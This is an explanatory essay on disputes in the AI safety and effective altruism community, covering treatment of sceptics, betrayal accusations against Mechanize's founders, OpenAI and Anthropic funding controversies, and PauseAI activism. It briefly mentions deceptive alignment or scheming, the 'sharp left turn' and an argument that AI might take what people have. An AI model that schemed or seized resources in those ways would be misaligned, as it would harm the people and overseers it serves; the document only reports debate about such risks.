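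Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* describes the response to its author's self-described "coming-out post" about no longer being an AI doomer. Hundreds of people responded on several platforms. The author thought the best criticisms were mostly very good, and they changed the author's mind about one part of the argument and strengthened another. The phrase "coming out" suggests, perhaps jokingly, that the author expected trouble, but the response was mainly a long debate.

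### Paying for criticism

Some institutions have sought out sceptics. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that challenged its views on AI, and Quintin Pope won one of the two $50,000 first prizes. Some safety researchers fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that keep it aligned, and they cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope argued that evolution offers no evidence for such a turn. A $37,500 second prize went to an essay that put the chance of deceptive alignment, another name for scheming, below 1% by default.

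The prizes show that a sceptic could earn money and recognition from the field's main funder, but they are weaker evidence of persuasion. Jason Schukraft, who spoke for the contest's organisers, said the winning entries had not changed the judges' views much. He added that it was no surprise the entries were more sceptical than the judges, because the contest had asked for the best challenges.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the EA Forum, Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued that a pause was unlikely ever to become global. She thought a global pause would be harmful anyway, because enforcing it would require a world government that might become a permanent tyranny. The comments were sharper than those on Barnett's posts, but the debate was still about the policy. When accused of attacking a straw man, Belrose asked whether simply disagreeing about what a policy would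 do counted as one.

### Why outside criticism is often hostile

The forum writer titotal, who has written many articles against the case for AI risk, offers an explanation for why so much outside criticism is angry or careless. It starts from something Sempere also noticed, that worried people work hard on their case while unconvinced people move on.

titotal also draws a comparison with religion, but to make a point about manners. Missionaries are polite and arrive with well-prepared answers, while hardly any atheists go from door to door. Someone who waited at home to hear both sides would meet many courteous believers, then go online and find mostly rude atheists. That person might conclude that the believers had the better case, but the difference in manners would have told them nothing about whether God exists.

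The few outsiders who do put in the effort usually have another motive. They may think the movement is dangerous, dislike its leaders, belong to an opposing political camp or enjoy mocking it. These motives tend to produce hostile writing. Safety advocates had about half a billion dollars in funding by titotal's estimate, while almost nobody made a living from scepticism.

One reader doubted that motivation explained so much, arguing that good work on both sides comes from people who care about the truth and that paying an angry critic would not make them more rigorous. People also lost money and standing by doing much of the early work on AI risk. Another reader suggested a compromise: strong motivation is necessary for a careful critique but not sufficient. That version is more plausible, and it still means that the quality of the criticism people happen to see is a poor guide to whether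 the critics are right.

The account matters for dissenters because a community that has mostly met hostile critics may expect the next one to be hostile too. It also suggests that members should value criticism from insiders, who know the arguments. But titotal warns against relying on insiders alone. Many have jobs, friends and partners in the movement, and those who lose interest in AI risk may leave without writing anything.

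titotal's own experience was mixed. The community was "in general quite lovely" and offered plenty of praise, but the work took a great deal of time, was sometimes unpleasant and harmed titotal's mental health. It had also earned nothing. Nobody needs to punish a critic for that to be a bad bargain.

### What the votes can show

Barnett's April 2024 post scored 134, while the forum post that warned about Mechanize a year later scored 104. This suggests that the community doesn't suppress every sceptical opinion. However, neither forum seems to have published a count comparing sceptical posts with worried ones, and a few popular examples can't replace one, because sceptics whose posts did badly are much harder to find.

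The scores are net totals, so +134 could mean that nearly everyone approved or that a large minority disapproved. The forum also lets readers register disagreement separately from upvotes, so a reader can upvote Barnett for a clear argument and still think that following his advice would be a disaster.

One LessWrong user wrote that people get much further on the site by defending worries about AI risk than by dismissing them. Another user conceded that this tends to happen, called it unfortunate and asked for ideas to reduce it. On the EA Forum, a member predicted that anyone who used a new pseudonymous account to argue that human-level AI was very unlikely to come soon would earn far less karma per post than for equally careful posts defending more popular opinions.

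An experiment could use new accounts to post pairs of essays matched for length and quality of argument, one sceptical of AI risk and one worried about it, and compare their scores. The new accounts would not have the advantage that Barnett and Turner had as established writers with a following.

Sceptics may be ignored more often than they are punished. When titotal looked through a year of posts featured by the EA Forum's editors, none clearly came from an AI sceptic. titotal also compared the responses to two critics of the movement. A hostile magazine article had prompted a lot of discussion and replies from well-known figures, while the philosopher David Thorstad's careful, peer-reviewed paper against the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence received modest upvotes and a few comments. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that being polite doesn't help them get heard.

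## Betrayal accusations against founders of AI companies

Sceptics who posted on the safety community's forums were mostly argued with or ignored. Three sceptics got a much angrier response in April 2025, when they started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. Some critics said the founders had betrayed the people who funded and trusted them. Members of the community had made related complaints about OpenAI and Anthropic, but people on both sides of the Mechanize dispute discussed in more depth what a dissenter might owe to former allies.

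### The announcement and the reaction

*Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) described a plan to build simulated workplaces where AI systems could practise ordinary jobs. All three founders came from Epoch AI, which Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022 and which got much of its money from Open Philanthropy. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, an AI agent receives a task in an imitation office with an email inbox, a chat program, a code editor and a browser. It is rewarded if it succeeds and penalised if it fails, then tries again.

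The founders called the potential market "absurdly large", because workers in the United States earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion. They predicted that automating all this work would greatly raise living standards, and they wanted that to happen as soon as possible. Their investors included Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

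Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor." Her reply, quoted in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), also called the company the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Another user took the announcement as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on the most advanced AI. Besiroglu, Mechanize and Epoch did not immediately respond to Fortune's requests for comment. Epoch shared the announcement on X and wished the founders luck, which one EA Forum member saw as a tacit endorsement.

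Matthew Barnett later wrote on the forum that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" simply because he co-founded an AI start-up. He did not name the person, but another participant took it to be Elmore and said she had only expressed what many people felt. In the remark that Dyos quoted, which was addressed to Besiroglu, Elmore cited the danger of AI and did not mention a grant or a promise.

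Reactions on the forum were generally milder. One worried member had asked the founders on X to explain in detail why they thought the project was low-risk, and urged others to raise their concerns without personal attacks. Someone else wondered what was left to explain, since Barnett had for years been one of the forum's most active participants in debates about AI risk. Several people were not upset, some because they had never considered Epoch part of the safety community.

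The critics accused the founders of using safety money for the opposite purpose, damaging the trust that researchers with mixed views need, and changing sides too quickly. They also thought that speeding up AI was wrong no matter who did it.

### Whether safety money paid for the company

One forum member told Barnett that nobody was attacking him merely for founding a start-up. The member said people objected because he had taken money meant to make AI safer and was now allegedly using the results to make it more powerful, but admitted not knowing which results Mechanize used. The first version of the comment said that the funders wanted to slow AI down. Another member, Chris Leong, thought this was inaccurate, and the author changed it to say that they wanted to understand trends in AI capabilities to make AI safer.

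Barnett denied the accusation point by point:

- He had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI and redirected it to speeding AI up.
- Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and it had no financial or operational overlap with his earlier work.
- It did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools developed in his previous jobs.
- As far as he knew, the grant that supported him had never said anything about slowing AI.
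- Even if it had, past support from a donor could not oblige him to follow that donor's views for the rest of his life.

Epoch's donors paid for research, and Epoch produced research that people across the field used, including people who disagreed with its staff. Donors who got the work they paid for do not normally have a claim on what an employee does next, so the complaint about money is fairly well answered.

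The point about tools is harder to settle. Leong said the word "meaningfully" left so much room for interpretation that he didn't know exactly what Barnett had denied. He was not accusing Barnett of being vague on purpose, but he and others had become more careful after trusting claims by OpenAI and by Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor later convicted of fraud. Barnett replied that his critics had offered no evidence and were still treating the charge as credible after he had clearly denied it. He had compared this to cult behaviour, then conceded that the comparison had probably made the argument more heated.

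Barnett was right that people who allege misuse of funds should have evidence, and Leong was right that the denial was hard to check. A list of any Epoch tools Mechanize would use, and on what terms, would have been more informative than a statement that it would make no meaningful use of them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, raised a more ordinary version of the concern when he wondered whether the company would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. Someone who thinks AI risk is negligible could ask the same question, since a charity shouldn't give departing staff valuable property for free. Nobody in the forum discussion showed that Epoch had done this.

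In a later discussion, a forum member wrote that the founders had "basically" used Open Philanthropy's money to develop a start-up idea. When someone asked for a source, the member agreed that the funder had not knowingly supported Mechanize. The member had looked for signs that the founders were already building products to automate jobs while at Epoch, but found only research on what such automation might do. The member still thought it likely that Epoch salaries had supported some of the early thinking.

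That is plausible, because Epoch's newsletter had published the argument that most of AI's value will come from broad automation, and Mechanize is a bet on the same idea. But anyone could read the newsletter, including entrepreneurs who had never received a grant. It would be strange to bar researchers from acting on conclusions they had already published, and a funder who wanted that restriction would have needed to ask for it.

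### Whether they damaged trust that others rely on

Leong's main complaint, which does not depend on what was in any grant, was that the founders of Mechanize had used up trust that belonged to everyone. He called the company's founding a "burning of the commons". He argued that organisations that forecast AI progress benefit from hiring people with different opinions, because they correct one another's biases, and that people need to be able to share information with forecasters without worrying about how the forecasters will use it. In his view, this works only if researchers who are less worried about AI don't use what they learn to profit from speeding it up.

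An invented example shows how the actions of a few founders could make it harder for other sceptics to get hired. A forecasting group thinks a sceptical researcher would improve its work by 10 points. It also thinks 5% of sceptics would leave to start a capabilities company, and that each one who did would do 100 points of harm. The expected harm is 5 points, so the group hires the sceptic. After seeing what the Mechanize founders did, it raises its estimate from 5% to 15%. The expected harm is now 15 points, so the group turns the next sceptic away, although that person has done nothing wrong.

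Some forum members discussed whether effective altruist organisations should choose staff who share their values more closely. Others concluded that the community had wrongly assumed that an organisation working on a related subject shared its fears. Epoch had encouraged that assumption to some extent by raising money on the EA Forum in early 2023 and advertising jobs there as late as December 2024. One commenter pointed out that the three founders are harder to blame personally for this because these were Epoch's decisions.

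The founders had also made their opinions easy to discover. Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI for more than a year. One forum member listened to several hours of podcasts featuring the founders and was confident that they had never accepted the usual arguments for AI risk. This listener thought Barnett and Erdil were almost openly mocking those arguments toward the end of one long conversation. Another commenter said that any funders worried about the views of Epoch's employees were partly responsible for asking questions or demanding some kind of guarantee, and that outsiders didn't know whether anyone had.

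Leong's argument about consequences can be correct even if the founders broke no promise. But the accusations can do the same kind of damage as the departures. A sceptic who sees former colleagues called traitors may decide never to join a research group funded by safety donors, and the group then loses a dissenting opinion. Neither Leong nor his critics offered figures on hiring, so the size of either effect is hard to judge.

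### Whether they should have waited

Barnett rejected the idea of a lifetime duty to past funders. One commenter thought this addressed only an extreme version of the criticism, because a temporary duty would support the critics' case just as well. Governments often restrict what officials may do for a period after leaving office, partly to prevent corruption and partly because even the appearance of using public service for private gain does harm. The safety community can't enforce such a rule, but it can criticise people who ignore it.

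The commenter then described a hypothetical lawyer who wins a competitive job at an environmental group called Treehuggers and is trained and mentored there for several years. The lawyer then uses the skill and reputation gained there to move straight to a timber company for much more money. The commenter would regard the lawyer as more or less a traitor and a sellout, even if no written rule forbade the move.

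Parts of this fit Mechanize well. The founders gained experience and a reputation at an organisation that philanthropists supported, then moved to a business with a very large possible payoff. They also left no gap between the two. Barnett had already left Epoch when the company launched, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month, Dyos reported. The lawyer's job was also competitive, so someone more committed to the cause could have had it, and the same may be true of jobs at Epoch.

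The analogy is weaker in other respects. Treehuggers is an advocacy group that presumably hired the lawyer to argue for forests, whereas Epoch studied AI progress and employed people with a range of views. A lawyer learns a client's confidential plans and could use them against the client, but much of Epoch's work was public. The comparison would be closer if the lawyer had spent more than a year publishing articles in favour of logging while still employed by Treehuggers. Treehuggers would also probably not wish the lawyer luck in the new job, as Epoch did. If anyone had a grievance, it was the donors who had supported Epoch because they feared AI.

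The commenter who came up with the analogy would "probably acquit" Barnett and thought "traitor" was a poor choice of word. They mainly argued that an obligation can exist without a written condition, and that someone whose new job is similar enough to their old one could be obliged to explain themselves.

A waiting period would be fairer if organisations announced it in advance. Nobody in the discussion said how long the founders should have waited, and employees can't comply with a waiting period of unspecified length. Waiting would also have done little to satisfy people who mainly fear what Mechanize makes, because they would have had the same reason to oppose the company if it had launched in April 2026.

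### Whether speeding up AI is wrong in itself

Some critics objected to the founders' work without claiming that it broke any obligation. They thought making AI more capable raised the chance of a catastrophe, so the founders were doing something bad even if they believed it was good. One member of the community said it should stay open to criticism of its assumptions but also condemn people who adopt unusual views with unreasonable confidence and then act on them in ways that seem likely to do damage.

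Another member distinguished three possible explanations: the founders believed the company was bad for the world but wanted the money anyway, they had talked themselves into a convenient belief, or they had reached their view honestly. The member had a vague impression that the founders had been sceptical for too long for either of the first two to fit easily. This is a reasonable inference, at least for Barnett, whose published arguments predate the company. It affects how much to blame the founders but doesn't settle whether the company is dangerous.

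In defence of Mechanize, one of its investors wrote on the forum that they were far more concerned about "geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that do advanced research, than about economically useful AI. Another defender, who doubted that human-level AI was near, found it strange that anyone took the company so seriously, when start-ups with wildly ambitious goals usually fail. The founders did not expect quick success. According to The Decoder, Barnett thought AI that could do any computer-based job was 10 to 20 years away, while Besiroglu and Erdil said 20 to 30.

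Opponents doubted that anyone could automate the whole economy without also speeding up the race to build AI that outperforms human researchers. One added that if AI makes human labour worthless, the AI or its owners will have less reason to trade with people and more reason to take what they have. On this view, the founders' optimism about ordinary automation depends on someone solving the alignment problem, which the company was not trying to do.

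The founders have also written an essay on technological determinism, which one forum critic described as an excuse for avoiding moral responsibility by claiming that everything is already decided. Any such defence is in tension with the founders' stated reason for starting the company, which was the benefits of full automation. If one company can't change when full automation arrives, it can't do much harm by trying to speed it up, but it can't bring the benefits any sooner either.

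This disagreement is about AI risk. Someone who accepts the opponents' arguments has good reason to ask the founders to stop, to refuse to work for them and to lobby for laws against their work. The same reasons would apply to a founder who had never heard of effective altruism, so they can't show that Barnett, Besiroglu or Erdil betrayed anyone.

### OpenAI and the problem of good intentions

People suspected that safety money and talent end up making AI more dangerous long before Mechanize existed. Hoffman argued this in 2017 in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, recounting how Elon Musk became worried about AI after hearing Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Nick Bostrom's arguments, and then co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman. People with money but no technical expertise gave it to parties they trusted to reduce the risk, and in Hoffman's view, the recipients used it to make the problem worse.

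Hoffman's reasoning started from DeepMind, which then seemed well ahead of everyone else. A developer with a comfortable lead has time to stop and check its work. Once a close competitor appears, each side may skip safety steps for fear that the other will finish first, and each has more reason to hurry when the other does. OpenAI also planned to publish its results, which would help other competitors catch up. Hoffman thought that even if neither company's work led toward superintelligence, OpenAI would draw attention and recruits away from groups working directly on the problem. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was larger than its recent grants to four such groups combined, and overseeing it would take some of Holden Karnofsky's time.

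Commenters disputed much of this. Several pointed out that Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu already had research teams, so the field had never been a contest between two companies. One argued that DeepMind had done far more to start a race when its program AlphaGo beat a champion Go player, which led to new investment in Korea. Others thought AI researchers would take safety more seriously if it came from an organisation that was also good at building AI.

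Hoffman described OpenAI's founders as people trying to do good and did not accuse them of bad faith. The criticism came closer to an accusation of betrayal when the discussion turned to OpenAI's promises. Musk was still talking about making AI widely available, while people close to the company said privately that it would not really be open. A defender of the company pointed out that two of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had explicitly said they would not release dangerous work, and that OpenAI's mission statement discussed the issue. Hoffman replied that this looked more like "strategic ambiguity" and suggested distrusting all the company's specific promises because they contradicted one another.

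After OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman in November 2023, a forum member argued that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had been an obvious mistake. The member said that Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who had worked at OpenAI, should face consequences. According to the member, the grant had gained little influence, made OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people to work there. The member also thought donors should expect a company to break its commitments when it stands to make enormous profits by doing so.

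One defender of the grant replied that Open Philanthropy had been paying for influence, not trying to speed OpenAI up. The defender also noted that when the board fired Altman, prediction markets gave a substantial chance that he would not return, in which case the board seat would have looked like a good purchase. Another warned that punishing people before investigating what went wrong teaches others to hide their mistakes. A funder that makes a terrible bet has not necessarily betrayed its donors. The stronger complaint is against anyone at OpenAI who gave the funder insincere assurances, but the grant's critics did not identify any.

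### Anthropic and promises made in conversation

In one of the first forum posts about Mechanize, the poster feared "another situation like Anthropic", in which people with ties to effective altruism start a company that ends up making AI more powerful. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety work, led its first large funding round.

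An Anthropic employee replied on the forum that the comparison was poor, because Anthropic's founders had said explicitly that they wanted to make AI go well, whereas Mechanize mostly made no claim to altruistic motives. This difference makes Anthropic sound better, but it also makes the company easier to accuse of betrayal than one that openly sells automation, because Anthropic asked for trust on the basis of its good intentions and can later break that trust.

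The most specific accusation against Anthropic is that its leaders gave people the impression it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Some members of the safety community made this complaint in March 2024, when the company released Claude 3 and said it outperformed competing models on many tests. Others, including people who worked at Anthropic, said they had never understood the strategy that way and had expected the company to be careful about when it released powerful models. The company has argued publicly that researchers need the most capable systems to study their dangers, and that a cautious developer near the frontier can influence the rest of the industry.

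Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because much of the disagreement is about what people said or implied in conversation. If a founder told a prospective donor or employee that the company would stay behind the frontier, that person has a real grievance, even if they now think staying behind would have been a mistake. If the founder only expressed general caution and listeners took it as a firm commitment, they have reason to be disappointed but less reason to feel deceived.

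### What became of Mechanize

By 2026 Mechanize had narrowed its work to software. It described itself as a company that sells the leading AI labs training environments in which models practise tasks such as fixing faults in a program. Its long-term goal was still to automate all valuable work. In April 2026 it announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*.

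In August, Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Mechanize had about 35 employees, and *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) put the proposed deal at more than $1.5 billion, though Google may have paid a different amount. Google completed the hiring deal in September, and Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026).

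Google wanted its AI to write better code and evidently thought the people at Mechanize could help, so the forum member who had expected the company to fail like other ambitious start-ups looks too dismissive. This strengthens the complaint that the founders sped up AI, but not the complaint that they misused grants, because a company can become valuable without having taken anything from a previous employer.

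The accusations do not seem to have hurt the founders' careers. Their investors and customers came largely from the technology industry, where automating work is seen as a benefit, so the safety community had little power over their income. A junior researcher who depended on safety grants would have been far more vulnerable to the same accusations. Any private losses the founders suffered, such as lost friendships, are not on the public record.

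The founders also kept arguing with their critics. In 2025 they published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The founders complained that the book offers almost no empirical evidence for its central claims. They also rejected its comparison between AI training and human evolution, because evolution acts only on DNA while training adjusts an entire neural network.

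Readers on the EA Forum responded to the founders' arguments. One replied that training differs less from evolution than it looks, because developers adjust the network with a simple general rule and have very little fine control over the result. Another said that many arguments about future AI have to rely on logic, since the behaviour may not appear until systems are much more capable. A third was largely convinced by the case for doom but thought the book presented it poorly, and wished the founders had answered a stronger version.

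Someone who respected people on both sides found the founders' essays interesting but "very angsty", and thought there was clearly some bad blood. They had also seen attacks on the founders on LessWrong that seemed over the top. A year and a half after the launch, community members were still willing to read and debate the founders' work, but some had stopped giving them the benefit of the doubt. One forum member reported becoming much less interested in anything else the founders wrote because their arguments in their own defence were so poor.

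### When betrayal is more than disagreement

Leong would not call anyone a traitor, because the word turns one action into a permanent trait, but he was comfortable calling the founding of Mechanize "a betrayal of sorts". Another member thought this language confused harm caused by poor analysis with betrayal, which requires breaking a commitment. This member had seen no convincing evidence that the founders or Epoch had done so.

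The second view is closer to the truth, provided that "commitment" covers more than signed contracts. An applicant who pretends to share a donor's fears to get a grant has misled the donor, whatever the paperwork says. A founder who recruits staff by promising caution owes them either caution or an honest announcement that the plan has changed. Someone who openly stated their disagreement before taking the money is in a much stronger position, and judging by the public evidence, Barnett did. Besiroglu's position is a little less clear. One forum critic suspected that Epoch's founders had misrepresented the organisation to donors and thought Besiroglu had behaved badly, but cited no false statement by him. Others replied that he had made his scepticism public.

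An accusation of betrayal is also stronger if the founder used something an outsider could not have had, such as confidential advice, unpublished tools or access granted on trust. General skill and published findings are weak grounds for complaint, since nobody can leave them behind when changing jobs. The amount of money involved is weaker still, because a billion-dollar payoff gives a founder a motive to betray others but doesn't show that they did.

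Critics can test their reasoning against a move in the opposite direction. Jacob Coxon took a salary from Anthropic for four months, then resigned and publicly condemned the leading AI companies. His criticism carried authority partly because he had worked there. Anyone who thinks that accepting one side's support creates a duty not to oppose it soon afterward should have the same complaint about Coxon. Critics who object only to the founders of Mechanize need to identify a promise that the founders broke and Coxon did not, because otherwise they are objecting to the founders' opinion of AI.

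## Pressure from members who want a halt to AI

The founders of Mechanize faced critics who thought they worried too little about AI. Some members of the safety community, by contrast, have fallen out with it because they think it is too friendly with companies whose work it calls dangerous. The best known, Holly Elmore, called one of Mechanize's founders a traitor. She runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI. She has lost a community she belonged to for a decade over the argument. She has also tried to make people who work for AI companies feel ashamed.

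### Holly Elmore's break with effective altruism

Elmore organised effective altruists at Harvard, where she earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology, and later worked at Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research organisation. She described her early doubts in a mid-2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira (Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*). When she first became convinced that AI was dangerous, she asked why nobody was telling the public. People told her the idea sounded too weird and would make the community look bad, so its members had better solve the problem themselves.

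After ChatGPT came out, polls suggested that most American adults would support a six-month AI pause, and Holly Elmore thought this removed the old excuse for not advocating one. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalled that her colleagues were less keen than she expected, so she started the campaign herself. She says the campaign forced her to quit her job.

Some of the criticism that hurt Elmore most came from allies. In February 2024 she led a protest at OpenAI after writing in a press release that the company had changed its charter, when it had changed its usage policy. She corrected the mistake and told the protesters. Mikhail Samin, who attended, still thought the protest misled people. He said OpenAI's work with the Pentagon consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans, and he wanted the community to find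 a way to prevent such mistakes. Elmore took this as an accusation of lying, and wrote that she had spent part of the evening sobbing in a bathroom. Samin replied that he was saddened by her distress but that she had misunderstood his complaint, which was about the final wording. They were arguing about accuracy, not about how dangerous AI is.

In June 2025 Elmore wrote in her running thread, *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, 2022), that effective altruism had "a serious courage problem". She said she saw fear in people's eyes when they considered opposing AI companies or losing the "legitimacy" of being associated with them. The comment scored +39. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed with the gist and said he had struggled with courage himself, especially while at OpenAI. Another researcher, Esben Kran, said the policy professionals he met were terrified of saying "extinction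 risk" or "pause". These first-hand accounts are useful, but some of those professionals may avoid the word "pause" because they think a pause is a bad idea.

Elmore eventually posted a farewell on the EA Forum. She called herself a hypocrite for telling people they couldn't change AI companies from within while she tried to change effective altruism from within. She said she would mute or block many of the forum's members elsewhere, and would not go to parties where she had to be nice to their "compromised friends". "If you work for an AI lab, we will not be friends," she wrote, though lab employees could still contact her to pass on damaging information or get help leaving.

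Elmore had described the movement as a kind of extended family, so leaving it was a real loss, though she was the one who cut ties. The forum's response to her was mixed. By her account, the moderators reprimanded her for being upset with other members in the same week that they featured one of her posts. PauseAI US ranked very well in the forum's 2024 donation vote but narrowly missed receiving money. She said readers had "downvoted to hell" her follow-ups to the farewell. Members seem to have been fairly receptive to her cause but much less so when she attacked them.

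### How many members want a pause

One reader answered the farewell by quoting a poll in which only 5% of voters wanted to accelerate AI. The poll, which had only 39 voters, came from *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025), posted on the EA Forum on 9 August 2025. Denkenberger asked readers to place themselves on a 21-point scale, from subsidies for superintelligence everywhere to never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people.

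| Preferred policy | Share | Votes this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause AI now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause at a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate AI in a safer US lab | 5% | 2 |

Of the 39 voters, 15 wanted an immediate pause or a permanent ban. Including those who wanted a conditional pause brings the total to 23. Denkenberger warned that the sample was tiny and possibly very biased. People who vote in a poll about slowing AI probably care more about the question than most. Even if the voters had been a random sample of members, the true share wanting an immediate pause or a ban could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 54%.

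Of the 27 people who voted on a second question, between 67% and 74% thought it was acceptable to work at an AI lab in some capacity, and about half of that group accepted capabilities work. A companion poll of about 30 rationalists, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* (2025), had a similar result. Its voters supported an immediate global pause more strongly than any other policy, but they also thought it was fine to take a safety job at a lab.

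Elmore's policy was therefore not unusual among these voters. Matthew Barnett was closer to being the dissenter, since he noted early in the voting that nobody else had been so favourable to acceleration. Elmore dissented mainly on how members should treat people who work for AI companies. Another reader of her farewell made this point when someone quoted the 5% figure, taking her targets to be people who think the labs may well kill everyone and still work for them or befriend people who do. Such people could easily have voted for a pause.

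The poll also doesn't measure who has influence. In a discussion of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, one forum member complained that most of the movement's money and power backed a race to build superintelligence "safely". Another cited the poll in reply but conceded that the typical forum user might not represent the people with money and power. Elmore had made a similar point in June, dismissing the views of members in other countries because the influential ones were in the Bay Area and Washington. Someone who holds the most common view on the forum could therefore still be a dissenter in a Berkeley office.

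### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose step-by-step estimate of AI risk Sempere had defended, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. He left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models and the written principles behind it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith said the job might be the best way he could help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He wasn't sure, and wanted to find out by trying it.

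He spent much of the post answering objections:

- **Anthropic may do more harm than good by speeding up the race.** He thought it probably did more good, and felt worse when he imagined the industry without it. He also thought a person could do good work inside a harmful organisation.
- **People who want to restrain AI should work from outside.** He called restraint extremely important, but thought that someone still had to learn how to make powerful AI safe. Labs could also promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger.
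- **Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent.** He accepted that he was adding to this problem.
- **He would lose the freedom to speak.** The company would have to approve only what he wrote about his work there. If he found he could no longer write as he wished, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.
- **The job would distort his judgment.** He planned to stay in touch with people who held other views and to keep his finances in a state that made leaving easy.

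Carlsmith also put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. If anything, he had become more pessimistic about the risk, so he is a clear example of someone who changed his work without becoming less worried.

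On X, Elmore called Carlsmith a sellout. She told Shapira that Carlsmith had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it, and that as a moral philosopher he knew better. She thought he took it because helping to make Claude was too exciting to miss. After reading her reply, an interviewer who had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith wondered whether that sympathy had been too forgiving.

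Another reader, commenting on LessWrong, asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in Anthropic, since someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He said he would take the shares for now, partly to donate more and partly for his own freedom, security and family, and might give them up later. This answer supports Elmore's suspicion that self-interest played some part, but it doesn't show that his other reasons were insincere.

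The insult was not the typical response. The EA Forum copy of Carlsmith's post scored +137, slightly more than Barnett's 2024 post on why he was optimistic about AI.

### The argument over shaming lab employees

Elmore thinks public disapproval is needed because everything else encourages people to work at AI companies. The companies offer high salaries, prestige and admired colleagues, and Kokotajlo said they had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that doing so might kill everyone. If a new employee's friends all offer congratulations, nothing counters these incentives. One reader who leaned slightly against Elmore's farewell post agreed that conformity and fear were the main reasons more people didn't speak out against lab jobs.

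Elmore also thinks polite argument fails, since people who have thought about AI safety for ten years have an answer ready for every objection. In her view, giving them the benefit of the doubt helps the companies, because proof that the critics were right might come only with the catastrophe. In June 2026 she wrote on her blog that hesitating to correct people who build dangerous AI would "sell out the entire world for their comfort".

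That month Elmore also proposed a thought experiment called "Holly's basilisk". She asked lab employees to imagine that the danger became obvious and governments stopped AI development in time. The public would want to know who had knowingly put everyone at risk, and might demand international trials like those at Nuremberg. She ruled out vigilante justice and said that people who helped fix the problem might reasonably avoid jail. She mainly wanted employees to picture this future and quit.

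Shapira is a member of PauseAI US and agrees with much of this, but he objected to punishing people retroactively. He thought campaigners should persuade lawmakers to ban the work and punish anyone who did it after the ban.

He also distinguished criticising what someone does from guessing why they do it. Elmore had said that one new OpenAI employee was secretly insecure and would rather have joined Anthropic. Shapira pointed out that she didn't know this, and that an overconfident person could behave the same way. He thought people deserved the benefit of the doubt about their motives, and that a wrong guess gave them an excuse to ignore her better arguments. Elmore calls that attitude "toxic charity". She replied that people lie about their motives, and that a rule against saying so protects the liars.

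Motives matter when the public is deciding which experts to trust, but critics can often raise the problem without guessing at anyone's motives, as the LessWrong commenter did by asking Carlsmith about his shares. Another of Shapira's suggestions, that prospective employees make demands together before joining, also required no guessing. They could demand, for example, the right to say publicly that somebody should stop the company.

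Other critics doubted that lab employees should quit at all. Owen Cotton-Barratt downvoted *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), in which Elmore told them to quit. He thought the advice was overstated and probably harmful. The people he knew did not seem to be inevitably corrupted, and he thought experience at a lab could give someone's warnings more weight. His comment scored +52, compared with +2 for the post. Elmore had argued in the post that one safety-minded person could not influence a company of 1,000 that was locked in a race. She told another reader that lab jobs also kept people quiet, including those who only hoped to get one.

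A forum member called Jason took neither side but thought people underestimate the effect of money and prestige on their judgment. He suggested that lab employees live well below their salaries, keep enough friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them leave. These precautions would also weaken the overlapping ties that make quitting hard.

Jason then asked what would happen if every effective altruist left the labs. Elmore said that almost nothing would change there, but that the safety movement would speak more clearly. Shame works best on people who care what the safety community thinks, so it would probably drive out the most worried employees first, and the companies would replace them with less worried ones. Much of the disagreement is about whether the worried employees make AI safer. If they do, their departure would be a serious loss, but it would matter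 little if Elmore is right that they have no real influence. Neither side offered much evidence.

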